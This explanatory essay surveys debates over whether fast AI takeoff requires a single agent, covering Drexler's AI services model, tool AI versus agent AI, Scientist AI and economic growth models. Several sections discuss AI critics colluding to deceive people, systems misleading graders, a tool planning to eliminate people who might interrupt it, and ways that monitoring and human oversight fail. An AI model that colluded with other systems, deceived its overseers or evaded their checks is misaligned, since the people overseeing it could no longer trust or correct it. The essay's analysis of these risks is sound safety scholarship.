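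Drexler thinks a collection of AI services can be generally intelligent, because building a new service is also a task that a service can perform. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A collection that includes a service for building services has that ability, even if no single service in it does. This is why he calls the services comprehensive.

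In his phrase, "stable systems build stable systems". A released model is a fixed piece of software. When the development services produce a better version, developers test it and replace the old one with it. Self-driving cars already work this way. The manufacturer pools data from the whole fleet, trains a new version centrally and sends it to the cars, which don't redesign their own software.

Drexler's loop counts as "recursive self-improvement" by the definition in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might progress beyond human level. The report uses the term for any process in which AI helps to produce better AI, with "self" meaning only that the process refers back to itself. Drexler's loop differs from Yudkowsky's picture in how the next version is chosen. Yudkowsky imagined a system that judges changes to itself by its own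 goals and protects those goals. In Drexler's loop, developers choose the next version by its test results, and the old version has no preference about what replaces it. This difference would disappear if training gave a development service goals of its own, because it could then influence the design of its successors.

Drexler also argues from timing. In the usual takeover story, an AI first becomes good at improving AI and later uses that skill to acquire others, such as planning to seize control. At some point, its developers would therefore have a system that is excellent at AI research and not yet dangerous. They could use it immediately to speed up their existing research, and building it into a self-improving agent would add work for no obvious gain. The argument shows that developers would have an alternative to the agent, but not how much time they would have to choose it. If Yudkowsky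 was right that research draws on the whole mind, the dangerous skills might follow soon after the useful ones.

### From a request to a tested product

Drexler describes how a collection of services would handle an engineering request. Suppose a city wants software to plan its bridge maintenance. One development cycle would go roughly as follows.

1. A conversational service discusses the request with the city's engineers, asks about anything unclear and writes an informal description of what they want.
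2. Another service turns the description into a technical specification, which states the goals, the budget and the data the software may use.
3. A design service generates candidates, simulates them and scores them against the specification. It draws on a library of tested components and earlier designs. It also consults a model of what people tend to approve of, which can catch requirements that nobody thought to state, such as not closing every bridge at once.
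4. A building service trains the best candidate on the city's data.
5. Critic services try to make the result fail and compare it with rival designs. The engineers look at the findings and decide whether to use it.
6. After release, a monitoring service collects failures and complaints, and the development services use them to train the next version.

People organise large design projects in a similar way. A single all-purpose agent given the same request would have to do the same work, and Drexler argues that combining the steps in one agent would hide them without removing any. No service in the cycle has the task of improving itself or of looking after the city's bridges indefinitely. As automation advances, Drexler expects people to do less technical work and to spend their time describing what they want and judging the results.

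### Broad knowledge for a narrow job

A system that designs or translates well may need to know a great deal about the world, but Drexler uses translation to argue that such knowledge need not make it dangerous. To translate a history of chemistry well, a system needs some chemistry, some history and an idea of what motivates people. Google's translation system of 2016 learned from tens of millions of sentence pairs. Researchers then trained a single network to handle 12 language pairs almost as well as the best single-pair networks, without making it any larger. Sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced similar patterns inside it, which suggests that it had learned to represent meaning apart from any one language, though its job was still to take in text and put out text.

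Drexler also thinks stronger optimisation would keep a service closer to its task. If developers score a translation system on both quality and cost, any computation it uses for something else lowers its score. They don't need a formal definition of translation, because the training examples and scoring determine in practice what the system does.

Drexler leaves open how many tasks are like this, and he warns that the same broad knowledge could create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that pursued profit without limits. Translation is a favourable case because the job ends when the text comes out. A service that manages a building project for two years also has a bounded task, but it must plan, spend money and get around obstacles. Cost pressure only removes behaviour that earns less than it costs, so it would not remove profitable deception, such as misleading the people who grade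 a system to raise its quality score.

### Human oversight outside the research loop

Oversight takes time, so a company that skipped it might overtake one that did not. In the example above, full automation cuts a research cycle to five days. If a committee took two days to approve each of the five steps, the cycle would take 15 days, and a rival without a committee would move three times as fast.

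Drexler answers by distinguishing three ways people can be involved in the research. Participation means doing part of the work inside the loop, which can slow it down. Guidance means setting the research's aims and assessing its results, for example by trying out new components in real products. Monitoring means watching how information flows, where computing power goes and what the new components can do, so that people can intervene if something looks wrong. People can guide and monitor research while it continues, so neither has to slow it down.

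He considers this safe enough for basic research because its products are algorithms, training methods and tools, which don't act on the world directly. Most of the danger comes from applications, and he expects people to stay closely involved there for commercial reasons, because a product that ignores what its users want is a bad product.

This shows that fast research leaves room for human oversight, but not that the oversight would work. Drexler explicitly leaves aside which kinds of misbehaviour the monitors should look for and how they should intervene. If a cycle takes five days and the monitors need a month to find a flaw in a component, six later generations may already contain it. Research and applications may also not stay separate, since a model that can run code or reach the internet during training can affect the world before anyone releases it.

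### When collusion is likely to fail

At these speeds, people would need AI systems to do much of the monitoring and criticism, and those systems might collude to deceive them. Drexler considers a hard case in which people question several superintelligent systems, any of which might have a reason to lie. He lists conditions that make collusion easier and, for each, a contrasting condition that makes it harder.

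| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems take part | Many systems take part |
| It works even if some refuse to join | A single refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposing goals |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decides once, and most actions stay hidden |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their situation |

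Drexler argues that good engineering tends to produce the harder conditions anyway. Developers will ask several different systems for proposals because that leads to better answers, and use different critics because they find different mistakes. They can run each system as a fixed copy with no memory of earlier questions and give it only the information its task requires.

Suppose 20 critics review a false answer, each has a 90% chance of staying silent, and the answer gets through only if all of them do. If the critics behave independently, the chance of that is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are copies of one model and always respond alike, it is still 90%. Adding critics therefore helps only to the extent that they differ. Someone also has to recognise which objections are sound, because a critic can attack a true answer as easily as a false one.

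Some writers imagine systems intelligent enough to infer one another's existence and coordinate without communicating. Drexler replies that such systems would also infer that others had different training and served as judges or competitors, and would see that joining a deception was risky. He cites Christiano, who had written that the argument for robust collusion rested on many implicit assumptions and that nobody had yet made the argument explicit.

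Drexler concludes that designers can make collusion hard, not that companies will do so. Copies of one model that share a memory and work together for weeks would meet several of the conditions that make collusion easier.

### Description, forecast and advice

Much of Drexler's model describes AI development as it was in 2019. Researchers were automating parts of their own work and building products for particular jobs, such as recognising faces or steering cars. From this he forecasts that the same pattern can continue to superintelligence, and that very capable services will arrive before any agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do any intellectual task that people can.

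He also advises developers to keep to the pattern deliberately by separating products from the systems that build them, using varied services that check one another, and writing safety guidelines based on existing good practice. He thinks they are more likely to accept this advice than a request to slow down.

But he doesn't predict that everyone will follow it. He writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects people to build AGI agents "unless actively prevented", because many researchers want to and good services would make it easier. He also lists other risks, including misuse by bad actors. He does claim that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" beyond what services provide, and his critics mostly disagree about this.

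Drexler's forecast alone is enough to counter the strict claim that a fast takeoff requires a single agent. If services could automate nearly all of AI research, recursive improvement could happen through them, whether or not anyone took his advice. The weaker claim, that competition will push developers towards an agent anyway, depends on whether agents would perform better.

### Would an integrated agent perform better?

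In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He mainly objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubted that all tasks divide neatly. Writing the comments, for example, required Ngo to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed through conversations and reading, that kept changing. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. A unified agent might well have parts, but Ngo expected systems that learn how to organise their parts to outperform systems whose parts have roles people can specify or understand. Counting any useful piece of computation as a service would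 not avoid the problem, because every lobe of the human brain would then be a service, and a collection of services could be as dangerous as any agent.

Ngo also sees efficiency as a reason for integration, because people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed similar faculties, a single system that had them all and learned new tasks quickly would avoid a lot of retraining.

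Ngo's other evidence was that the only general intelligence we know of evolved in individuals with open-ended goals. Deep learning resembles evolution in relying on a lot of semi-random search. But evolution selects for survival, while deep learning selects for success at tasks, which weakens this comparison too. The history of engineering may be a better guide, but no earlier technology could do everything humans do, so it's unclear which comparison should count for more.

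Shah expected integrated systems to win for a more practical reason. In computer vision and language processing, researchers had repeatedly got better results by training one network on a whole job (end-to-end training) than by assembling separately designed parts, and the same seemed to be happening in robotics. Structured approaches need less computing power, so Shah expected services to come first and integrated systems to replace them gradually.

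Drexler replied by email that agents seem simpler or more efficient only because of an "illusion of simplicity" created by hiding the mechanism inside a box. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an agent would be easier to design, but a weaker one to Shah, because training can find a mechanism that works well without anyone designing or understanding it.

Shah then separated the question of whether a system consists of distinct parts from the question of whether it pursues long-term goals, which the debate had treated as one. The disagreement with Drexler was mainly about the first. Shah thought it reasonable to predict that a large, opaque network could specialise in a bounded task and never search for long-term plans, but still worried that training might produce a hidden process with its own aims. So even if integrated systems perform better, that is only a reason to expect the leading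 capability to be one system, not to expect that system to have open-ended goals.

Some designs fall in between. One commenter on Shah's summary described several services, such as a translator and a keyboard corrector, that all use one language service. Each could send its errors back to the language service so that developers could train the whole group together. Shah broadly agreed, but expected the information passed between the services to become harder for people to interpret.

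*Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper, argues that systems of cooperating agents are a better route to AGI than ever larger single models. Its mathematical case for specialists begins with what it calls the Average Trap. If one task works best with a setting at 0 and another with the same setting at 10, a shared setting of 5 suits neither. A model that minimises its average error across many tasks will therefore do worse on them overall than a set of specialists would.

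They then compare how fast each approach learns. In their model, a single system's error after training on *N* examples is proportional to *N*^(−1/*D*), where *D* is the number of dimensions of the whole problem. For *K* specialists, with a router that sends each input to the right one, the error is proportional to *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions of the most complex single task. If *D* is 12 and *d* is 3, halving the error takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as much data for the single system, but only 2³ = 8 times as much for the specialists.

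The size of this advantage depends on the assumptions. Liao and colleagues suppose that the tasks separate perfectly, that the router makes almost no mistakes, and that the single system makes no use of the structure in its data. Real networks use that structure. Some contain their own router and specialists, and Drexler mentions one such Google network with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Ngo doubted that tasks separate cleanly, and the derivation doesn't settle this, because it only calculates how much specialists would gain if they did.

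### Would services only delay the agent?

Even if services are competitive, something has to combine them. In the bridge example, the steps follow a fixed order, but a new kind of problem would need someone or something to decide which services to use and how. Ngo suggested that an "overseer" service for arbitrary tasks would need to know a lot about the world and make very long plans. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether a divided system can compete.

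Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and it might give the whole system an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. But in his report, Drexler argues that the pressure to hand over strategic decisions is weak, because such decisions rarely require a machine's speed and people can evaluate the AI's advice before acting on it.

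A related worry is that someone could build an agent out of the services almost at once. Drexler expected a period in which people could use superintelligent services to prepare defences before any superintelligent agent existed. In a comment on Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why anyone would wait, since an impatient developer could connect a planning service to one that carries out plans, and both to the internet.

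Shah replied that nobody would have trained this combination as a whole to pursue a long-term goal. Its behavior would depend on what people asked the planner for, and they could read each plan before approving it. Dai had objected earlier that a developer in a hurry might remove such checks, and that a planner asked to cure cancer might propose something that killed everyone. Another participant thought Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a task for any service and would want people to break it down first. Shah found Drexler's position reasonable but did not think his arguments were strong enough to convince everyone.

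Ngo thought unified agents would eventually overtake services, because they would have a more efficient structure and would try harder to improve themselves. If so, services could still drive the first part of a fast takeoff and an agent the rest. The delay before the first agent appeared would then help people only if it lasted long enough in calendar time. In a takeoff of a few months, for example, the first agent might appear after three weeks. Services might have advanced enormously by then, but people would have had very little time to build and install defences, however quickly the services could design them.

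### The proposal after language models

Large language models soon provided a test of some of these predictions. In 2023, Drexler judged that his AI services model fitted the facts quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he had not expected. He had imagined a separate specialised system for each service, but a single large language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Developers adapted it to particular roles with extra training or written instructions.

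Drexler took this as a sign that general ability makes specialisation easier. He also conceded that it significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be much more complex than a set of services. Such agents, he acknowledged, might be easier to build than he had thought. A language model with no goals of its own can still play the part of an agent that has them. Ngo was therefore largely right that many services would share the same abilities, but developers still used those abilities for bounded tasks.

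Drexler restated the proposal in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) and described intelligence as a resource, not an entity. He now uses large institutions as his model. For example, no single person understands everything about a flight to the Moon, and no unified agent controls it. Planning teams suggest options, decision-makers choose among them, other units carry out limited tasks, and monitors report problems so that the plans can change. Drexler proposes that AI systems compete to write the plans, that people choose among them with AI advice, and that specialised systems do the work within fixed budgets. This divides up the job of Ngo's overseer.

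Drexler still holds that developers can build very capable systems without open-ended goals, so the danger depends on their design choices. Competition remains a concern because companies could choose to include such goals.

Drexler's institutions are created deliberately, but Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, another Google DeepMind paper, consider a version that nobody plans. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. In their example, a group of agents can produce a financial report even if no member could do it alone. Agent A coordinates the work and asks agent B to find news and company filings. Agent C extracts the figures, agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends, and agent A assembles the result.

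Such networks would form mainly because they save money. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies have a reason to use cheaper specialists and software that sends each job to the right one. Shared communication standards already let agents from different companies find and use one another. A network might become generally capable slowly, as agents join, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better coordinator.

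It might also go unnoticed, because nobody would be testing the network as a single system. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems that no single member could solve, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of data. People could also be part of the network, doing physical or specialist jobs for agents that set the objectives. The paper proposes several layers of safeguards, including agent markets closed off from the open internet and the financial system, with human checks on anything that leaves them.

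The patchwork hypothesis supports Drexler's view that general capability can come from many limited systems. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that a group can act as a single agent, as a corporation does, with aims that differ from those of its members. A takeoff could therefore begin with many limited systems and still end with one goal-directed agent made up of them.

Genewein and colleagues describe a similar path from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which they mean AI more capable than large organisations of people. Agents might coordinate through markets or under central direction. An AI chief executive could communicate directly with every member of a huge organisation, so the organisation would need few layers of management. A group could also improve recursively, because dividing the work saves resources that the group can use to add members and specialise further.

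So far, however, the specialisation in such groups is often superficial. Many consist of copies of one general model with different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues attribute much of the groups' efficiency gain to working in parallel. They say it is still unclear whether near-identical models can achieve the extra benefits that human groups get from members with different skills.

Drexler's account of recursive improvement doesn't require AI systems to differ from one another, since thousands of copies of one model working in parallel could also automate AI research. But his argument about collusion depends on real differences between systems. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that agents may be copies of one model, because this reduces conflict within the group, but the same similarity would make it easier for them to collude.

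## The tool AI proposal and the pressure to turn tools into agents

A service in Drexler's sense can act within its task, as a self-driving taxi does when it steers. Tool AI is a stricter proposal, in which the AI computes and reports an answer, and people decide what to do. A map program that suggests a route is a tool because someone else does the driving.

The map program comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he did not recommend it. One of his objections was that the institute assumed any general AI would be an agent.

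Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps considers several routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. Users who dislike the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking them would serve. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can separate these steps in nearly all existing software, so he thought they could build general AI the same way and leave out the instructions to carry out the action.

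Another user reposted this part of the critique for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, in which Karnofsky rejects the idea that self-improvement would turn a tool into an agent. He argues that people could run a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. If it needed more data, it could report what to collect and why. People could then automate the collection in one field at a time, after seeing that it worked as intended. On this account, recursive improvement doesn't need an agent, although it might have to wait for people between rounds.

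### Can people safely follow the advice?

Yudkowsky replied later in 2012. *Superintelligence 16*, from Grace's notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, says his main point was that a safe tool is hard to specify formally. Suppose a tool reports that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer. Biologists could not confirm this by reading the sequence, and a full record of the tool's reasoning might run to billions of steps, so the tool has to select what to explain. If designers score explanations by whether users like them, training will favour pleasing ones. Scoring them by how well things turn out will reward even a false explanation if it leads people to do the right thing.

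Yudkowsky also doubted that most software resembles Google Maps. A car's computer adjusts the fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

Grace's notes partly answer the worry about deception. Designers can score a plan by what would happen if people carried it out, instead of scoring a message by what would happen if people read it. A tool searching for plans to make paperclips would then put the most productive plan first, even if it sounded so terrible that nobody would follow it. Making the plan more persuasive would not raise its score. But people could still miss a harmful detail. In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace points out that an AI can only warn people about a side effect if it knows that they might mind.

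Bostrom discussed tools alongside three other kinds of AI. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts independently, possibly towards distant objectives. An oracle can be a tool, but it can also be an agent whose only permitted actions are its answers. An agent oracle with the goal of answering correctly might steer its users towards easy questions. Even an oracle that worked perfectly could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, so misuse would be a central danger in a world led by oracles.

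Bostrom also thought that the safety of tools might be an illusion. To replace a superintelligent agent, a tool would need a very powerful search process, and the software might plan its own search. It could then find a plan that starts with acquiring more computers and eliminating the people who might interrupt it. He concluded that it might be better to build an agent openly, so that programmers could see which criteria determined its behaviour.

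For this to happen, the software must be able to act on plans about its own search. A program that only returns a ranking cannot do that unless someone has given it control over outside resources. Grace also questions whether a powerful tool has to search for plans at all. A program could describe the consequences of a plan its user had already made, and its designers would select its outputs for accuracy rather than for their effect on the world.

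### Are agents worth more to buyers?

Even if people can build safe tools, they may not want to keep using them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent and more commercially valuable than tools.

The commercial argument for turning tools into agents is partly that customers may want a task done for them. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach a destination, and might prefer not to drive. Human involvement also slows decisions. If human checks take up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed of trading.

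Human involvement may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with help from chess programs. Grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders, but players later let the programs suggest moves and picked among them. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, were increasingly deciding games. Gwern also cites YouTube, which switched from a system that predicted the next video to one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its choices. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

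These examples are convincing for fast, repeated decisions with a clear measure of success, but less so for projects in which people can check the work occasionally. Grace observes that daily check-ins would cause little delay, while approving every decision about an AI's internal resources could make it extremely slow. If an AI writes a program in 1,000 steps and a person takes a minute to approve each one, the approvals take nearly 17 hours. Reviewing only the finished program might take half an hour. The company can therefore get most of the benefit by letting the AI act freely within a job, without giving it an open-ended one.

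Some buyers would want an agent with an unlimited goal, such as Ngo's example of maximising shareholder value, because it might be worth a great deal to its owner even if it harmed everyone else. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could delay the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

The essay *Keep the Future Human* calls on governments to block autonomous general AI that is smarter than people, and argues that tools would still support an enormous industry. It also proposes combining limited components into very capable systems that people can monitor. The essay may be right if a ban applies to everyone, but it doesn't show that a company selling only tools could keep its customers if a rival were free to sell them agents.

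### Do agents learn better?

Gwern also argues that agents will be better than tools at answering questions, which is all that tools do. An agent can always answer without acting, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This is true only if the agent has learned when acting doesn't help.

A more substantial reason is that a system can learn from much less data if it chooses the data itself. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,024 degrees, at which a material starts to fail. If people give it the results of tests at random temperatures, it will need about a thousand of them to get within about a degree. If it chooses the temperatures, it can start at 512, move to 256 or 768 depending on the result, and finish after ten tests. In the general version that Gwern cites, the number of examples needed for an error rate of *ε* falls roughly from 1/*ε*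 to log(1/*ε*).

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, is another example. It first learned to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never come up in the human games it had learned from.

But in the temperature example, choosing the tests well reduces the number needed, no matter who runs them. A tool could recommend 512 degrees, wait for a technician to run the test, then recommend the next temperature, and it would still need only ten tests. Many of Gwern's other examples involve choices inside a computation, such as which part of a picture a network examines closely or which training examples it uses next. These choices can improve a network's answers without giving it any aims in the outside world.

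A technician would be a serious obstacle if the research required thousands of experiments a day, or if a robot had to adjust its grip many times a second. But this repeats the commercial argument about human delay, and an agent with a bounded task would remove that delay.

The success of language models also counts against the idea that broad intelligence requires agency. They acquired most of their general knowledge by predicting text that people had already written, without choosing the text or acting on the world. But Gwern notes that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could imitate agents after this kind of training.

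### Turning a planner into an agent

The separation between calculating and executing is easy to undo. Suppose a company has a planner that ranks ways to get its website's response time below one second. Engineers normally read the ranking and decide what to do. Then they write a short program that runs the following loop.

1. Send the planner the latest measurements and ask for a ranking.
2. Carry out the option at the top.
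3. Measure the response time and add the result to the planner's data.
4. Stop if the response time is below one second. Otherwise, return to step 1.

At first, the website takes 3 seconds to respond. The planner ranks "restart the slowest server" first and predicts a response time of 0.8 seconds. The program restarts the server, but the time only falls to 2 seconds. Given this result, the planner now ranks "add a server" first. The program adds one, the time falls to 0.9 seconds, and the loop ends.

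The planner is the same ranking function as before, but the planner and the loop together are goal-directed, because they choose actions for their expected results and switch to another action when one fails.

| | Planner alone | Planner in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| One system | Yes | Yes |
| Goal-directed | No | Yes |
| Coherent goals | No goals, but its rankings may be consistent | Only if the rankings are consistent |
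| Open-ended goals | No | Only if people remove the limits |

The loop does not make the rankings more consistent. If the planner's rankings depend on the wording of the request, the program may add a server in one round and remove it in the next.

Whether the goal is open-ended depends on the stopping rule and the available options. If the engineers delete step 4 and ask for the fastest possible website, the program will never finish. If it can also rent servers on the company's account, it may keep spending. So the loop does not create an open-ended goal by itself, but adding one takes very little work.

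A tool might even recommend that it be turned into an agent. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* starts from the idea that the best plan makes the most effective use of the available resources, which include the AI itself. In the website example, "let the planner control the servers" would probably score higher than "have an engineer check the ranking every hour". In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong adds that plans may work better if the AI oversees them, so the highest-scoring plans will tend to lead people to use the AI again. This can happen even if the tool has no preferences. Designers could exclude the AI from the resources it considers, but a planner that can propose new software could still propose another program to do the same job.

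People often turn tools into agents for convenience. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described usually writing a program to answer some question and, once it did so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. The commenter added that learning to do this safely had taken many errors, and that the results could still be surprising.

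### What developers built in 2025 and 2026

The leading AI companies have moved in the direction Gwern expected. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe them as increasingly focused on agents that could plan and act across almost every task people do. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, attributes this focus to commercial incentives, since users want such agents.

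Some of these agents do scientific research. The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI and several universities, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* reports that one of the system's manuscripts passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the second version of the system produced the paper without human-written templates. The report also covers Google's AI Co-Scientist, which researchers validated in three areas of biomedicine.

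In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research funding agency ARIA said it had started experimenting with AI in science. It described systems that form hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to begin again.

A tool that only reports could not do any of the laboratory work. But the AI Scientist's task is bounded because it ends with a paper, even though nobody approves each step. The laboratory loop has no natural end, but its scope depends on the question, equipment and budget people give it. These systems are clear evidence of demand for goal-directed AI, but much weaker evidence of demand for AI with open-ended goals. However, research projects may not be typical of commercial work, and an agent that a company uses to increase sales could have a much looser assignment.

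### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues instead propose a Scientist AI that, despite the similar name, would explain and predict without acting. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both components track uncertainty, so the system gives each answer as a probability.

Suppose an agent proposes releasing a modified bacterium to clean up an oil spill, and people want to block any action with more than a 5% chance of serious harm. The world model has two theories about how the bacterium will spread. The first has a 70% probability and implies a 1% chance of serious harm. The second has a 30% probability and implies a 30% chance. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.097, or almost 10%, so the system blocks the release. If it had relied only on the more probable theory, it would have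 allowed the release.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to check other AIs in this way, to help scientists make discoveries much faster, and to help people build superintelligent AI more safely. In research, it could recommend experiments as well as interpret their results. A test in a laboratory tank will help to decide between the two theories only if they predict different results. Scientist AI could therefore provide much of the advantage that Gwern expected from choosing data, while people decided which experiments to run.

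Several features are meant to keep the system from becoming an agent. Its training objective does not depend on what happens when it interacts with the real world. People can also ask it to predict what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. Otherwise, an election forecast might come true because it changed how people voted.

Bengio and colleagues also expect more computing power to make the system safer, because it should bring the system closer to the training objective's single best solution. They contrast this with experiments in which current AI systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

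The non-profit LawZero is continuing this work. In July 2026, its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical framework for arguing that such a predictor would be safe. In a non-technical overview, LawZero researchers argue that a system could have even unlimited understanding without any preference about how the world turns out. This goes beyond Bostrom's orthogonality thesis because it allows an intelligent system to have no goal at all. As with the theorems about rational choice, the mathematics applies to a real system only if the system meets the assumptions.

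*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that Scientist AI has practical and theoretical problems, and that a successful version would run into the same alignment failures as agents. It also questions how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. This could become a serious problem during a takeoff, because if most laboratories were using Scientist AI, a forecast for an imagined world without it would be a poor guide to how fast AI was improving.

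Another objection is that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it how likely each available action was to achieve some result, writing a program to carry out the best one, and repeating the process. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system could withhold answers that would influence the world in unethical ways, but this works only if the operator leaves it switched on. Karnofsky considered a similar case in 2012, in which a programmer releases an agent to gain power before anyone else. He thought such a person would also ignore theories of safe AI, and that the right response was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

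Operators who do want protection could use a fast automated check, so that an agent would not have to wait for a person to approve each action. This would weaken Gwern's argument about human delay, but the check would have to be able to foresee the harm in the agent's plans.

Scientist AI could also contribute to a fast takeoff. Many experiments in AI research consist of running code, so waiting for people to start each one would make the research much slower than it could be. Developers would probably connect Scientist AI to bounded services that run the experiments and return the results. The combined system would pursue a goal for the length of a research project, but it would need an open-ended goal only if someone asked for research without a limit.

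## What mathematical models of fast takeoff assume about agents

Economists and AI forecasters have tried to calculate how fast AI research would go if AI systems did all of it. Many of their models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Using ∝ to mean "is proportional to", it is:

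growth rate of *A* ∝ *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the efficiency of AI software. It doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. The training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

*L* is the amount of research labour, and λ (lambda) measures how well labour adds up when many researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 41%. The other exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about 24% unless labour grows.

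Until now, developers have kept progress going by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Once AI does the research, better software can supply the extra labour, because each doubling of *A* lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers. *L* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Suppose that β is 0.4 and that the first doubling takes 100 days.

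| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate with each doubling | About 7% faster | About 7% slower |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | Twice the original | Half the original |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 747 days | 1,393 days |
| Time for the eleventh doubling | 50 days | 200 days |

If λ is 0.5, each doubling is shorter than the last, and infinitely many would fit into about 1,490 days. That is physically impossible, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. But the first ten doublings still take two years, so growth can accelerate without producing a fast takeoff. If λ were 1, those ten doublings would take about 290 days.

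### Where one agent could make a difference

The equation is the same whether *L* comes from one agent, many services or a mixture of AI systems and people. It assumes that the labour goes into AI research, but a company's managers could ensure this by assigning the work. It has no terms for goal-direction, coherence or open-ended goals, and being one system matters only if it makes the labour more productive.

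A single agent might speed up research by preventing duplication. Suppose ten research teams each choose at random among ten equally promising ideas. On average, they will test only about 6.5 different ones. A single agent directing all ten teams could assign each a different idea, making research about 1.5 times as fast. The teams could get the same speedup without a single agent by sharing a list of who is testing what.

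If groups of any size waste the same proportion of their work, eliminating that waste leaves λ unchanged. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "recursive reproduction number" that plays the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*: gains compound only if it is above 1. In the paper's simplest model, making research more productive from the start speeds up progress but doesn't affect whether gains compound. By the same reasoning, a unified agent could turn slowing growth into accelerating growth only if it reduced losses that would otherwise take up a larger share of the work as the number of researchers grew.

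Such losses are likely at very large scales. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard models let research go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. But no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test each improvement, and some steps must wait for others.

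Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work and combine their results. At any given time, it limits how many researchers can be useful. If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes but takes longer to do so. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

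Copies of one model should be easier to coordinate than people, because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs. But they also share biases, and a shared outlook leads to duplicated work. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones. A diverse team could still follow a single plan to avoid duplicating work, and the plan would not need a goal that outlasted the project.

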